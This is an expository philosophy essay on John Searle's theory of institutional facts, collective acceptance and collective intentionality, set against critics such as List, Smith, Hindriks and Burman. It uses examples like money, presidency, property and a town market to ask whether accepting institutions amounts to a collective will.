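# Collective acceptance and institutional facts: Searle's theory and the question of a collective will

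## Institutional facts and the possible meanings of a collective will

A twenty-dollar bill is a sheet of cellulose fibre with green and grey ink on it. The fibre and ink explain such things as its weight, how it burns and why forgers find it hard to copy, but not why a grocer accepts it in exchange for food. Searle (2006) points out in *Social Ontology* that a full explanation would have to include a long legal story about the US Treasury and the Bureau of Engraving and Printing. It would also have to include the attitudes of the people who use the bill, because it would not be money if nobody thought of it as money.

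John Searle was an American philosopher who taught at the University of California, Berkeley. He worked here on social ontology, the study of what things like money, property, offices and governments are and how they can exist in a world made of physical particles. His theory is that they exist because people collectively accept that certain objects and persons have a certain status, which lets them do things that their physical make-up alone would not. People can accept a status without approving of it, and they often do so passively and without reflection. Other philosophers have explained the same institutions by shared commitments, conventions or the power of officials.

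All of these theories concern the people who live with an institution, so they bear on an old political question. If a whole population accepts its money, courts and government, does it thereby want something as a body? Politicians and reformers often talk as if it does. To judge whether they are right, it helps to know what sort of fact an institution is and what it could mean for a group to have an attitude.

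### Brute facts and institutional facts

A coin's weight is a brute fact, meaning that it holds whatever anyone thinks. The fact that the coin is a quarter is institutional, because it holds only within the human institution of money. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, gives the distance from the Earth to the Sun as another brute fact. People need an institution of measurement to state that distance in miles, but the distance itself does not depend on any institution.

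The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1958), in *On Brute Facts*, had used the word "brute" slightly differently. She asked what owing her grocer money consists in. She had ordered potatoes, and the grocer had delivered them and sent a bill. The debt is not a further fact beyond these. Yet these facts amount to a debt only against the background of buying and selling. The statement that she owes the grocer money does not describe that background, although it would make no sense without it.

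Anscombe called a fact brute only in comparison with some other fact. The fact that the grocer left potatoes at her house is brute compared with the fact that he supplied her with them, which is in turn brute compared with the fact that she owes him money. Searle uses the term absolutely, for any fact that needs no institution. His usage is now more familiar, but his simpler contrast can hide a warning in Anscombe's paper. The same order, delivery and bill could all be part of an amateur film, in which case nobody would owe anything. She thought that no one could list all such exceptions in advance. An observer who recorded only the movements of potatoes and paper therefore could not be sure that a sale had taken place.

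Searle connects institutional facts with constitutive rules, which make an activity possible. The rules of chess are constitutive because there is no such activity as playing chess without them. "Drive on the right", by contrast, is a regulative rule because it governs an activity that could go on without it. Constitutive rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain position counts as checkmate in chess, and bills issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money in the United States.

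Searle was not the first to notice the difference. Lorini and Żełaniec recount that in 1964 he credited it to John Rawls's essay "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), and they find a strikingly similar distinction in the work of Czesław Znamierowski, who wrote in Polish. The line is also not perfectly sharp. Searle says that people must follow at least a large subset of the rules to be playing chess, so a family that has never heard of capturing en passant may still be playing it. The important idea for institutions is that a rule can make a new kind of fact possible, such as the fact that someone has won a game, owes a debt or owns property.

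### How one person can be wrong about a fact that depends on attitudes

Searle distinguishes two senses of "objective" to explain how something can be money only because people think it is and still be money as a matter of fact.

In the epistemic sense, "objective" and "subjective" describe judgments. "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632" is epistemically objective because its truth does not depend on how anyone feels about it. "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is epistemically subjective. In the ontological sense, the terms describe how things exist. A mountain is ontologically objective because it would exist even if nobody perceived it, while a pain is ontologically subjective because it exists only if someone feels it.

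These two distinctions are independent of each other. The claim that Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney is a subjective judgment about objective things. If a patient has a pain in her lower back, that is an objective truth about a subjective thing, and a doctor who denies it is wrong. Money is like the pain in that its existence as money depends on attitudes, but it is an epistemically objective fact that this piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill. Searle says he would be mistaken if he believed otherwise.

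A customer who takes a dollar bill for a discount coupon is mistaken because whether it is money depends on the attitudes of people in general, and his opinion is only one among millions. The shop will still treat the bill as money. Many people can also be wrong about a particular bill. If bills count as money because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued them, then a very good forgery is not money, even if every shopkeeper in the country is willing to take it. It is harder to see how everyone could be wrong about whether dollar bills as a kind are money, since that fact depends on people's attitudes.

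Searle adds that although a bill is money only relative to the people who treat it as money, the fact that they have this attitude is not relative to anyone. It is a fact about their minds, and would remain one even if nobody else knew of it. So the question of what a population's acceptance consists in should have an answer, though it may be hard to find.

### What "we" could mean

In philosophy, intentionality is the way a mental state can be about something. Beliefs, desires and hopes have it, as well as intentions. Collective intentionality is the kind people express when they say "we believe" or "we intend" and mean themselves as a group.

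It is difficult to explain what it means for people to intend to do something together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) gives the case of two people who each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow. Even if each knows of the other's plan, it does not follow that they intend to visit it together. A shared intention therefore seems to be more than a sum of individual ones. But the case involves only two people's minds, and whatever intentions exist must be theirs.

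The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea of collective intentionality back to, among others, Jean-Jacques Rousseau's general will. It also contrasts two founders of sociology, Émile Durkheim and Max Weber. Durkheim explained social facts by a collective consciousness, which can look like a group taking control of its members, while Weber explained them by the attitudes of individuals.

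Searle tries to keep what is right in both positions. In his view all attitudes are in individual heads, but some have the form "we intend", which does not reduce to "I intend" plus beliefs about what others intend and believe. A violinist in an orchestra plays her notes as part of *our* performing the symphony. If she were practising at home and discovered that someone in the next room happened to be playing the same piece in time with her, the sound might be identical, but the two would not be doing something together. Such cooperation does not require goodwill. Two prizefighters cooperate in having a fight, unlike a man and the stranger he attacks in an alley.

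Whether social science needs these special we-attitudes is in dispute. Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), treats the question as open and suggests that Searle's own theory of institutions might work just as well with ordinary individual attitudes of which everyone is mutually aware. If so, an investigator could in principle find out whether people accept an institution by asking what each of them thinks and what each believes the others think. On Searle's view, those answers might not show whether people hold the we-attitudes that acceptance requires.

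### One town, one question, three kinds of attitude

List, a philosopher and political theorist, argues that people conflate three different things when they talk about what a group believes or wants, which he calls aggregate, common and corporate attitudes. An imaginary town with 9,000 adult residents can illustrate them. The question is whether the Saturday market in its main square should stay. Everyone agrees that it should stay only if it brings trade to the shops and the traffic it causes is bearable.

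An **aggregate** attitude is a summary of individual attitudes, made by some rule such as majority or average. Suppose a pollster asks every resident and gets these answers:

| Residents | Does it bring trade? | Is the traffic bearable? | Should it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 3,000 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the town opposes the market, but majorities also believe that it meets each of the two conditions for staying. No resident is inconsistent; only the summary of their opinions is. List finds this unsurprising, because a summary of many people's opinions is not the opinion of some further person. The result also depends on the rule. If the pollster had required three quarters instead of a bare majority, the town would have had no view on the market. List recalls that the political scientist William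 Riker argued on similar grounds that there is no "will of the people" independent of the voting procedure. An aggregate attitude can also exist purely as an outsider's statistic, which the residents never see and which has no effect on what they do.

A **common** attitude is one that every member of the group holds, with everyone aware that everyone holds it. For example, each resident would want the market to stay, believe that all the others want it, believe that all the others believe this of one another, and so on. The town in the table has no such attitude. It might have acquired one if all 9,000 people had stood in the square and raised their hands for the market in full view of each other. According to List, public ceremonies such as weddings and inaugurations create common attitudes in much the same way. Common attitudes matter because they let people coordinate. Many people, for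 instance, will join a protest only if they are confident that others will join too.

The definition is demanding because everyone must hold the attitude. List is flexible about how to define the awareness, and would allow a disposition in place of an endless series of beliefs. But if even one resident dislikes the market, the residents do not hold a common attitude in its favour. A country of millions will nearly always include someone who disagrees, so applying the definition to a whole country means loosening it or restricting it to the people who matter for the purpose.

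The awareness can also exist without the attitude. Suppose that all 9,000 residents privately dislike the market, but each believes that the others love it. The market may go on for years as if everyone supported it. List thinks such false beliefs may help explain how a regime that everybody hates can keep wide cooperation. He cites survey evidence that in 1968 most white Americans grossly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation.

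A **corporate** attitude is one that an organised group holds as an agent with its own beliefs and goals and the capacity to act on them. Suppose the town council decides by putting the two conditions to the residents separately. Both get a majority, and the council concludes that the market stays. It closes the square to cars on Saturdays, hires sweepers and turns down an offer for the land. The town, as an organised body, now has the goal of keeping its market, although two thirds of its residents are against it. List does not see this as a paradox, because a body that acts needs reasonably consistent attitudes and may have to overrule the majority on one point to respect the majority on others. A group can even hold a corporate attitude on matters that most of its members have never thought about, as when a state acts on what its intelligence services have told it.

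### From the town to the institution

If a collective will is an attitude of a group as a whole that sets the group's aims and could guide others acting on its behalf, only some of these attitudes seem to be candidates. The town's corporate goal is the clearest case. The poll result is a weaker candidate because it depends on the pollster's rule and need not guide anyone.

Institutions themselves seem to rest on a different attitude, common belief. List plausibly holds that a currency owes its value to common beliefs, and that presidents and judges lack the power of their office if people do not commonly recognise them as such. But a citizen can believe that a certain man is president, know that everyone else believes it too, and strongly wish he were not. A common belief that dollar bills are money is likewise different from a common desire for there to be dollars.

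One can also easily attribute the attitude to the wrong group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* distinguishes what an institution consists of, such as the judges of the US Supreme Court, from what keeps it in existence, such as the citizens' acceptance of the court's authority. List counts the court, a small organised body that hears arguments and issues rulings, among the groups that arguably have corporate attitudes. This does not show that the citizens have a corporate attitude towards the court, since accepting its authority does not by itself make them an organised body.

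Millions of people who go along with an institution might have any of these attitudes towards it, or none. They might all want it and know that they all do. They might share only the belief that it exists and that others will act accordingly. Or each might just expect the next shop to take the bill, without having thought any further about it.

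## Searle's account of how acceptance creates institutional facts

Searle illustrates the origin of institutions with a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall keeps strangers out because it is hard to climb. Over the years it crumbles until only a line of stones remains, which anyone could step over. But people still accept the line as a boundary they must not cross, so it keeps strangers out without physically blocking them.

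Searle thinks the decisive move that separates human beings from other animals happens when the stones of a community's wall can no longer stop anyone, but people still accept them as a boundary. The stones then have a status function, which is a function that a thing or person can perform only because people accept that it has a certain status. If people stopped accepting the boundary, the stones would keep nobody out, whereas the original wall would have stopped even a stranger who had never heard of it. Building the wall was not the decisive move. People gave the wall its function together, but a group does the same when it uses a log as a bench, and beavers build dams.

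The status can appear gradually, since a half-ruined wall might work partly by its height and partly by its status. But the status requires more than a habit of turning back at the stones. Sheep that had learned to turn back at the wall might also keep doing so for a while after it fell. Unlike the sheep, the villagers think that someone who crosses the line has done what he must not do. Searle similarly says that animals can respond suitably to a dominant male without according him any rights.

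### How one formula can build a civilisation

When people assign a status regularly, they follow a constitutive rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". Here the line of stones is X, the boundary is Y, and the context is the community and its neighbours. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle admits that this formula looks much too feeble to explain human civilisation, but he answers that people can apply it to its own results.

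In Searle's example, making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, and uttering that sentence counts as making a promise. Making that sort of promise counts as undertaking a contract, and undertaking that sort of contract counts as getting married. The Y at each level becomes the X at the next. Searle sees no limit to this layering except people's exhaustion and inability to follow the complexity.

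Institutions also depend on one another. Searle's employer, the University of California, deposits money in his bank account, and he uses it to pay his taxes and credit card bills. The bank, the university, the taxes and the debts all depend on statuses of their own. The context in the formula can be institutional too. In California, saying certain words marries a couple only if a qualified official is present, and the official is qualified only because people accept other rules. In a 2003 exchange with Searle, the philosopher Barry Smith objected that a theory built on contexts must also explain the contexts themselves. Searle replied that he had never required contexts to be free of institutions, and that his theory shows how institutions depend on one another.

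### Deriving a right and a duty

People go to this trouble, in Searle's view, because statuses give them power over one another. He calls the rights, duties, permissions and kinds of authority that come with a status deontic powers, from the Greek for duty. His basic formula for them is:

*We accept (S has power (S does A))*

S is a person and A is an action. Suppose that Americans accept that whoever wins an election under certain rules and takes an oath counts as president. Jones does both, so Jones is president. Americans also accept that the president may command the armed forces. It follows that:

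*We accept (Jones has power (Jones commands the armed forces))*

This is a right. Searle treats a duty as a negative power, which one can write by adding negations. The president must deliver a State of the Union message, so:

*We accept (Jones does not have power (Jones omits the message))*

Jones is physically able to stay at home that evening, but she lacks the authority to do so. Citizens do not have to think about Jones in particular, because she gets her powers by meeting the conditions for an office that they accept.

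Hindriks (2012), in *Collective Acceptance and the Is-Ought Argument*, gives a similar derivation for money. People in the United States accept that any paper the Federal Reserve issues is money, and that a creditor must take legal tender in payment of a debt. So if someone owes a dollar and has such a paper in his pocket, his creditor has a duty to take it. Hindriks argues that the inference is valid, but that it yields a real obligation from facts alone only if collective acceptance can create obligations without relying on moral principles.

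Seumas Miller, a philosopher with a rival theory of institutions, argues against Searle in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* (2005) that collectively imposing a function is not enough to create rights and duties, since social animals can use tools together without acquiring any. Searle could agree about the animals, because his claim concerns statuses, and people who accept a status accept the duties that go with it. But this reply makes the duty part of what people accept and does not derive it from anything more basic. It explains why there is a duty according to the institution, but not yet why someone who rejects the institution should care about that duty.

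### Reasons that do not depend on desire

People who recognise a deontic power have a reason to act that does not depend on what they feel like doing. Searle gives the example of a talk he has promised to give. When he wakes up he may prefer to stay in bed or visit a museum, but he still has a reason to give the talk. If he also comes to want to give it, that is because he recognises the obligation.

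Searle argues that money and political office, which people desire as much as anything, are worth desiring only because other people recognise reasons to act that do not depend on their own desires. A fortune would be useless if shopkeepers and courts respected it only when they felt like it. A man who keeps off his neighbour's land purely from fear of the police is not acting on a reason of this kind, though he behaves the same way as a man who is.

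How far such powers reach depends on who recognises the status. Searle takes an example from the economist Hernando de Soto. In Egypt and elsewhere, many people live on land that everyone around them regards as theirs, although they have no title deeds. Their neighbours' recognition gives them powers over the land, but they cannot borrow against it because banks require official proof.

### Making something so by representing it as so

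Searle began his career with the theory of speech acts, the things people do by speaking, and later used it to explain how people create statuses. Speech acts differ in how they relate words to the world. A statement such as "The cat is on the mat" is supposed to match how things already are, and is false if it does not. An order or a promise is supposed to get someone to change the world to match the words.

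A declaration makes something the case by representing it as being the case. When the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned", she represents the meeting as over and thereby ends it. American banknotes bear a sentence stating that they are legal tender for all debts. According to Searle, the officials who put it there made the notes legal tender by representing them as legal tender, rather than reporting an existing fact or ordering anyone to do anything.

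In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle claimed that declarations create all institutional facts. *Searle on social ontology* (2011), which quotes the claim, calls it the dogmatic part of his theory. Searle's one exception is language itself, which he has to exempt because people can declare something only if their words already mean something. He calls the representations that create statuses Status Function Declarations, and says they also keep statuses in existence.

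These declarations need not be explicit. A group of friends might say that they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives. If they go on like this, Sally becomes their leader, although nobody appointed her and they had no rule for choosing leaders. A status can therefore arise without a constitutive rule. Implicit declarations can also reinforce an existing status, as when someone introduces Barack Obama to Congress as the president.

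As evidence that such representations maintain institutions, Searle notes that people who want to change an institution often start with its vocabulary. The Russian revolutionaries wanted everyone to use "comrade" in place of the old forms of address, and feminists objected to "ladies and gentlemen". These cases show that people on both sides believed words helped to sustain a status, but not that the status would have lapsed without the words, since the revolutionaries also took the old elite's land.

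### One bank balance

For example, a hospital might pay a nurse $3,000 at the end of the month. A payroll clerk presses some keys, which counts as instructing the hospital's bank. Carrying out the instruction counts as making a payment, and the payment counts as the nurse's wages and settles the hospital's debt to her. The payment also depends on several other institutions, since the hospital and the bank are corporations, her contract is valid under the law of a state, and the dollars are US currency.

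The balance gives her a right:

*We accept (the nurse has power (the nurse spends $3,000))*

It also gives the bank a duty:

*We accept (the bank does not have power (the bank refuses her payments))*

Almost none of the people in the "we" have heard of the nurse, but they accept the general practice of banking, and she has met its conditions. If she pays her rent from the account, her landlord has a reason to treat the rent as paid even if he wants to evict her.

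When a bank credits a nurse's account with $3,000, the entry in its records is the declaration. It represents her as having the money and thereby gives it to her. If an employee types $30,000 by mistake, she does not gain the extra $27,000, because the bank is entitled to correct the entry. A record creates money only if someone makes it according to the rules that people accept, and otherwise it is just a false record.

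### Statuses with no physical bearer

It is hard to find an X in the nurse's case. Searle remarks that banks do not keep a drawer of money for each customer. In 1995 he had nevertheless held that money must take some physical form, even if only a blip on a computer disk. Smith replied that nobody can buy anything with a blip. The blip only represents the nurse's money, as it might represent gold bars in a safe.

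Debts raise the same difficulty. An IOU only records a debt, and many debts exist without any paper. Smith also imagines a family in Genoa that acquired a Dutch painting in Amsterdam a century ago. For ninety years no documents showed that the painting was theirs, and then a long investigation established that they owned it. If they own it now, they also owned it during those ninety years, although no piece of paper then counted as their ownership.

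Searle conceded that computer records and credit cards only represent money, but he did not think this damaged his theory. He meant the formula "X counts as Y in C" as a useful reminder that institutional facts depend on people's attitudes, and he could state the theory without it. He also did not think that X has to last as long as Y. The obligation created by a spoken promise, for example, outlasts the sounds used to make it.

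This reply works for promises, where there was once an X, but less well for a corporation, which can come into existence without anyone turning an existing object into it. Searle later accepted Smith's term "free-standing Y terms" for such cases and explained them by the powers of the people involved. He compares them to blindfold chess, in which two players call out moves without a board or pieces. A player still has a queen, in the sense that the rules allow the player to make certain moves. Likewise, to have a thousand dollars is to have the right to buy things, and coins and notes only mark how much of that right someone has.

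The repair seems a good one. It always requires people who gain or lose powers, but not an object that bears the status. The drawback is that the theory now depends on the power formula, while the better-known "counts as" formula covers only some cases. In *The Social Ontology of Money*, Hindriks thinks that Searle still has to explain how money can affect what people do if it has no physical reality. Hindriks considers whether money is, at least in some cases, a property of people and not an object. That is close to Searle's own remark that the real bearers of these powers are the people who buy and sell. On this view, the landlord presumably acts because of his belief that the nurse has paid and the records that he and his bank consult.

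### Rights that nobody recognises

If rights exist only because people accept them, then people seem to lack any right that everyone denies them. Miller objects that, on Searle's account, a morally degenerate society that never respected human rights would have none, and there would be no outside standpoint from which to criticise it. Hindriks (2013) likewise argues in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* that people have human rights even when nobody recognises those rights.

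Respecting a right is different from recognising it. A government that tortures prisoners while accepting that it may not do so violates a right that exists even on Searle's account. The hard case for his account is a society in which nobody accepts that prisoners have a right not to be tortured.

Searle holds that human rights are unusual status functions because a person gets them simply by being human, not by holding an office or owning something. He tries to respect two intuitions that seem to conflict. Burman (2018), in *A Critique of the Status Function Account of Human Rights*, quotes him as stating both that the universal right to free speech came into existence at the European Enlightenment and that it had always existed but was recognised only then. Searle thinks "exist" has a different sense in each statement. According to Hindriks, his answer is that an unrecognised right still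 exists in the sense that the person is still human and so still meets the only condition for having it.

In *The ontology of human rights and obligations*, Burman replies that this works for particular instances of a right but not for the right in general. The Genoese family could own their painting without documents because people accepted the general rules of ownership, which the family had satisfied. If a society accepts that all human beings may speak freely, a prisoner everyone has forgotten has that right too. But if nobody has ever accepted a right to free speech, there is no general rule for the prisoner to satisfy. Being human then doesn't give him the right, just as being a piece of paper doesn't make something money in a society that has no money.

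Searle also offers a justification of human rights. He argues that human beings are by nature animals that perform speech acts and that free expression is valuable, so there is good reason to recognise a right to it. Burman suggests that these facts about human nature and value might make the right exist, with collective acceptance needed only to recognise it. This would preserve the intuition that the right always existed, but human rights would no longer be institutional facts.

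Searle could instead give up the intuition. Burman discusses the philosopher Susan James, who holds that rights exist only where institutions can effectively enforce them, but adds that it can be wrong to treat someone in a certain way even if he has no right against it. Searle could say the same of societies that do not recognise a right. Many people will find this unsatisfying, because they think slaves had a right to freedom which their masters denied, not merely a strong case for being given one. The objection is serious for Searle's account of human rights but much weaker against his account of money or the presidency, since few people believe there are presidents whom nobody has ever recognised under any rule.

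### Whether institutions need language

Searle argues that institutions depend on language, using the example of a dog watching American football. The dog can see a man carry a ball across a line, but it cannot see him score a touchdown, because the man, the ball and the line are all there is to see. To see a touchdown, the dog would have to represent these things as having a further status. Searle concludes that it would need symbols to do this, because it could not get this thought from the physical scene alone. He requires only some way to symbolise a status and the duties that go with it, not a full human language with relative clauses.

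Hindriks replies that institutions obviously involve beliefs about how people should behave. If merely having such a belief counts as using a linguistic representation, then it is trivially true that institutions need language. If Searle means something stronger, Hindriks finds his claim implausible, because the villagers could have learned to treat the stones as a boundary by watching one another and seeing others frown at anyone who stepped across. They would need to believe that crossing was forbidden, but they might never have had to say so.

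The philosopher Colin McGinn pressed a similar point in The New York Review of Books in 2010. Searle imagines buying three beers in a pub and giving one to each of his companions. He says he need not speak, because just pushing a beer towards its new owner can be a speech act. McGinn wonders what would not count as one. By that standard, sitting down in a pub chair might be a speech act too, since it gives the sitter a temporary right to the chair. McGinn agrees that nobody can be married without the concept of marriage, but he sees no reason why people who share the concept must also put it into words.

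Searle's best reply is that the concept of an obligation is hard to acquire without symbols, because an obligation is invisible and can last for years, even while everyone involved is asleep. This may well be true, but it would show only that people need language to have the thoughts on which institutions rest, not that they create each institution by a declaration. A declaration also achieves nothing by itself, since a stranger who announces that he is king does not become king unless people accept him. Gouvea accordingly argues in *Departing from Searle in the Metaphysics of Institutions* that Searle's later account, based on declarations, still depends on his earlier account of collective recognition.

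The critics seem to be right about simple cases such as the stones and the beer. It is much harder to imagine a limited liability company or a thirty-year mortgage among people who could not state its terms, so language is probably indispensable in practice to most modern institutions. But even where there are words, they may not express a decision by the whole population. A legislature creates a new office on a particular day and in particular words. The people who later use the officeholder's title, or do as she directs, take her status for granted without declaring that they want it.

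## What Searle counts as acceptance

People who keep using an officeholder's title accept her status in some sense, even if they never declare that they want her in office. Searle changed his account of the attitude that acceptance requires. In 1990 he proposed a theory of how people do things together, and in 1995 he used it to explain institutions. By 2010 he had decided that institutions need much less than that theory describes.

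### Intending to do something together

The theory comes from Searle's paper *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also introduced the term "collective intentionality" in its current sense. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, quotes an example from it that is similar to the violinist example. When it starts to rain, people in a park all run to a shelter in the middle, each for his own sake. Dancers in an outdoor ballet might make the same movements, but each would run as her part of something *we* are doing. Searle calls her attitude a we-intention.

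Some philosophers had hoped to explain we-intentions in terms of ordinary intentions. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed, roughly, that a member of a group we-intends to do something if he intends to do his part, believes that the others will do theirs, and believes that they believe the same.

Searle answered with a story about a business school. Its graduates have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, and each believes that he can best help humanity by pursuing his own selfish interests. Each sets out to do so, knowing that the others share his belief and intention. They seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but they are not doing anything together. In a second version of the story, they meet on graduation day and make a pact to help humanity together by each pursuing his own selfish interests. They might behave just as they would have without the pact, but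 each would be carrying out his share of a common plan.

One could object that graduates without a pact do not intend to do "their part", because they have no joint plan. Searle replied that reading "their part" this way would make the definition circular, since it would explain a we-intention by an idea that already contains one. In the 1995 book he argued more generally that beliefs about one another's beliefs, however many people have, do not add up to a sense of doing something together.

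Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, objects that Searle offered only one counterexample, even though Searle himself had once written that a single counterexample cannot refute a philosophical thesis. In 1990 Searle also admitted that he had not shown that no reduction could ever succeed. The business school example does seem to defeat the definition it was aimed at, because one clear exception is enough. But it can't show that we-intentions are primitive, since someone may yet find a better definition.

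A we-intention exists in one person's head, and Searle insisted that what a person intends cannot depend on whether he is right about the world. Someone could therefore have a we-intention even if the partners he had in mind did not exist. Ludwig imagines three strangers who each dream that an angel has given them a part in blowing up the Golden Gate Bridge, alongside partners they will never meet. By coincidence, they set off their explosives on the same afternoon. Each seems to have the kind of intention Searle describes, but they did not intentionally destroy the bridge together. So even if every citizen of a country had a matching we-intention, they might still not share an intention, because sharing one also requires them to be connected in the right way.

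### From making a sauce to using money

Another of Searle's examples in 1990 was two cooks making a hollandaise sauce, one stirring while the other pours. In his 1995 book, he tried to use the kind of attitude these cooks share to explain how whole populations turn paper into money and candidates into presidents. Zaibert complains that Searle says little in the book about what this attitude is, and so has to rely on his 1990 paper.

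A theory of cooking together may not be able to explain a currency. The cooks intend a particular action, and they can tell when they have done it. Zaibert stresses that people can only intend actions they think they can perform, whereas they can believe or desire almost anything. A woman may want it to rain tomorrow, but she cannot intend that it rain. Accepting that dollar bills are money looks more like a belief than an intention, because it does not aim at any one action.

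Searle's wording in 1995 was looser than his theory. Han, in *Searle’s Theory of Social Reality and Some Social Reality*, quotes him as requiring that the people directly involved, and enough others in the community, "continue to recognize and accept the existence of such facts". Searle already allowed that they might merely go along with an institution, but someone who goes along with private property because he has never thought about it isn't really carrying out a joint plan with millions of strangers.

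In a 2002 lecture, *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*, Searle defined collective intentionality even more loosely, saying that people have it whenever they share a belief, desire or intention and are aware of sharing it. By this definition, the business school graduates would have it even without their pact, unless "share" already means something stronger.

### The weaker attitude of 2010

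In *Making the Social World*, Searle separated institutions from what people do within them. A buyer and a seller cooperate, as do two people who marry, so they need we-intentions. But money and marriage can exist as institutions without the cooperation of the population at large. Searle now said that collective recognition is enough, and that even indifference and apathy can support an institution. On his account, collective recognition can consist of each person individually recognising the institution, together with a mutual belief that the others recognise it too.

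Searle kept his argument about the business school, because he still thought that acting together requires an irreducible "we intend". But he now explained institutions with the kind of analysis he had rejected for joint action.

Hindriks sees this as a major departure and welcomes it, because he finds it plausible that people support institutions with a range of attitudes, some stronger than others. But he doubts that actions always involve the strong attitudes and institutions the weak ones. Tuomela had pointed out that withdrawing money from a cash machine does not involve cooperation in the way getting married does. Institutions can also involve strong attitudes, as when the members of a small club work together to keep it going. Hindriks suggests that finding out which attitudes support which institutions may be a task more for empirical research than for philosophical reflection.

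The revision weakens one argument from the existence of institutions to a collective will. On the 1995 theory, the existence of a currency seemed to show that its users had attitudes of the form "we intend". These attitudes would not by themselves have amounted to a common purpose, as Ludwig's example of the bombers shows, but they could have been a beginning. On the 2010 theory, a currency needs only people who each recognise it and believe that others do, which is close to what List calls a common belief. These people may also have a shared intention to keep their currency, but the existence of the currency does not show that they do.

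Searle defines a social fact as one that involves the collective intentionality of two or more people or animals. He says the existence of a society need not be a social fact, because its members do not have to share any collective attitude.

### From endorsement to resignation

In the 2010 book, Searle says acceptance runs from "enthusiastic endorsement" to "grudging acknowledgment", and he includes people who only acknowledge that they are helpless to change or reject an institution. Some readers had taken "acceptance" to imply approval, so he began to use "recognition" instead.

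Four people in a kingdom can all accept, in Searle's sense, that the king is king: an ardent royalist, a shopkeeper who never thinks about the king, a republican who campaigns for an elected president, and a dissident who gave up campaigning years ago. Only the royalist clearly wants him to be king, and the republican is trying to end the monarchy.

People who do not complain about an institution may take it for granted rather than feel enthusiasm for it. In a lecture published as *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle says that people in a healthy political system take rights, offices and courts for granted. Paradoxically, he says, statuses "tend to work best when people are unaware that they are there at all". On his view, people can recognise something without being aware of it. For example, a man can believe that Bill Clinton is president while thinking about something else, as long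 as he could bring the belief to mind. Searle also appeals to the Background, his term for the habits and capacities that let people act without representing rules to themselves.

If Searle is right about healthy institutions, the ones that work best may be those people have the fewest opinions about. If a pollster asked a shopkeeper whether he supported the monarchy, the shopkeeper might sincerely say yes, but he could have formed that opinion on the spot.

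Searle contrasts healthy systems with totalitarian ones, whose leaders look all-powerful from outside but are desperately insecure. Their institutions, too, work only as long as people accept them. Guns don't remove this dependence, because soldiers have to cooperate with one another and recognise a chain of command. Searle sees the collapse of the Soviet empire in 1989 as a withdrawal of acceptance from a system of statuses.

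Han objects that dictatorships can last a long time even when most of their subjects do not accept them. Searle could reply that the rulers and their followers accept them, but Han answers that these people are only a small fraction of the community, whereas Searle had required a sufficient number of its members. Searle's broad notion of acceptance gives him a better reply. If acknowledging one's own helplessness counts as acceptance, most subjects of a dictatorship probably do accept it.

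However, this reply makes Searle's account of 1989 less informative. Someone in East Germany who loathed the government in 1980 but saw no way to get rid of it already accepted it in the broad sense. When he stopped accepting it in 1989, what he wanted may not have changed. He may only have stopped believing that nothing could be done and that everyone else would go on obeying. In that case, the collapse shows that the regime had depended on what people expected, but it is weak evidence about whether they had ever supported it. The explanation also needs some evidence of acceptance besides the regime's survival, because otherwise it is circular to say that the regime fell because people stopped accepting it.

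### Accepting property, a law and a farm

Accepting an institution can mean several things, depending on what people accept. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, insists that any theory must distinguish an institution, such as private property, from the facts within it, such as the fact that a certain car is his. Rules connect the two, and one of his examples is the US Homestead Act of 1862, which gave ownership of a quarter section of land (160 acres) to anyone who lived on it, built a house there and farmed it for five years.

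A settler in the 1870s could therefore have accepted or rejected at least three things:

- the institution of private property
- the rule that five years of living on and farming a quarter section made it one's own
- the particular fact that the family next door owned its farm

He might have believed in private property but thought the Act a foolish way to distribute it. Or he might have accepted both and still denied that the family owned its farm, because he knew they had cheated. Searle mentions that members of the same family would apply for adjacent quarter sections and end up with one large farm, although the law was meant to create small ones. A socialist who wanted to abolish private property could still have agreed that the farm was theirs under existing law.

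In Searle's 2010 theory, people accept declarations. A review of *Making the Social World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that Searle treats a constitutive rule as a "standing" declaration, which covers every case that meets its conditions. People in New York could therefore accept the family's ownership without having heard of the family, in the same way that the public accepts the nurse's bank balance.

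It is therefore risky to infer what people think of an institution from how they treat particular cases. A merchant who bought grain from the family as theirs to sell gave good evidence that he recognised their ownership, but hardly any that he thought well of the Homestead Act. It also matters who does the accepting. Searle remarks that before there was federal law, whites simply stole property from Native Americans. The settlers' ownership could rest on acceptance by other settlers and the courts, even if the people who had lived there before did not accept it.

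### Whether a weak attitude can create a duty

Searle wants institutions to give people duties that do not depend on their desires, and it is not clear that he can get these from an attitude as weak as resignation. His favourite example is the duty to keep a promise. He says that, apart from the police, his only reason for driving on the right is that everybody else does. But he is bound by his promises even though, for all he knows, most people break most of theirs, because he created the obligations himself by making them.

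He agrees with Kant that promising would cease to exist if everybody always broke their promises. But as long as the practice exists, a person who makes a promise does something that explains why she in particular is bound. Most people have done nothing of the kind with private property or the government, because they were born into these institutions. Their duties would have to come from recognition alone. Hindriks thinks that such weak recognition cannot create these duties, and that people would need a collective commitment.

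Suppose a foreign army occupies a town and orders everyone to stay indoors after nine. One resident hates the army but believes that somebody has to keep order and that the army now has the authority to do so. On Searle's view, she can recognise a duty to stay in even though she would love to go out. He compares her to someone who has overwhelming evidence for something they very much do not want to believe. The evidence gives that person a reason to believe it, whatever they would prefer.

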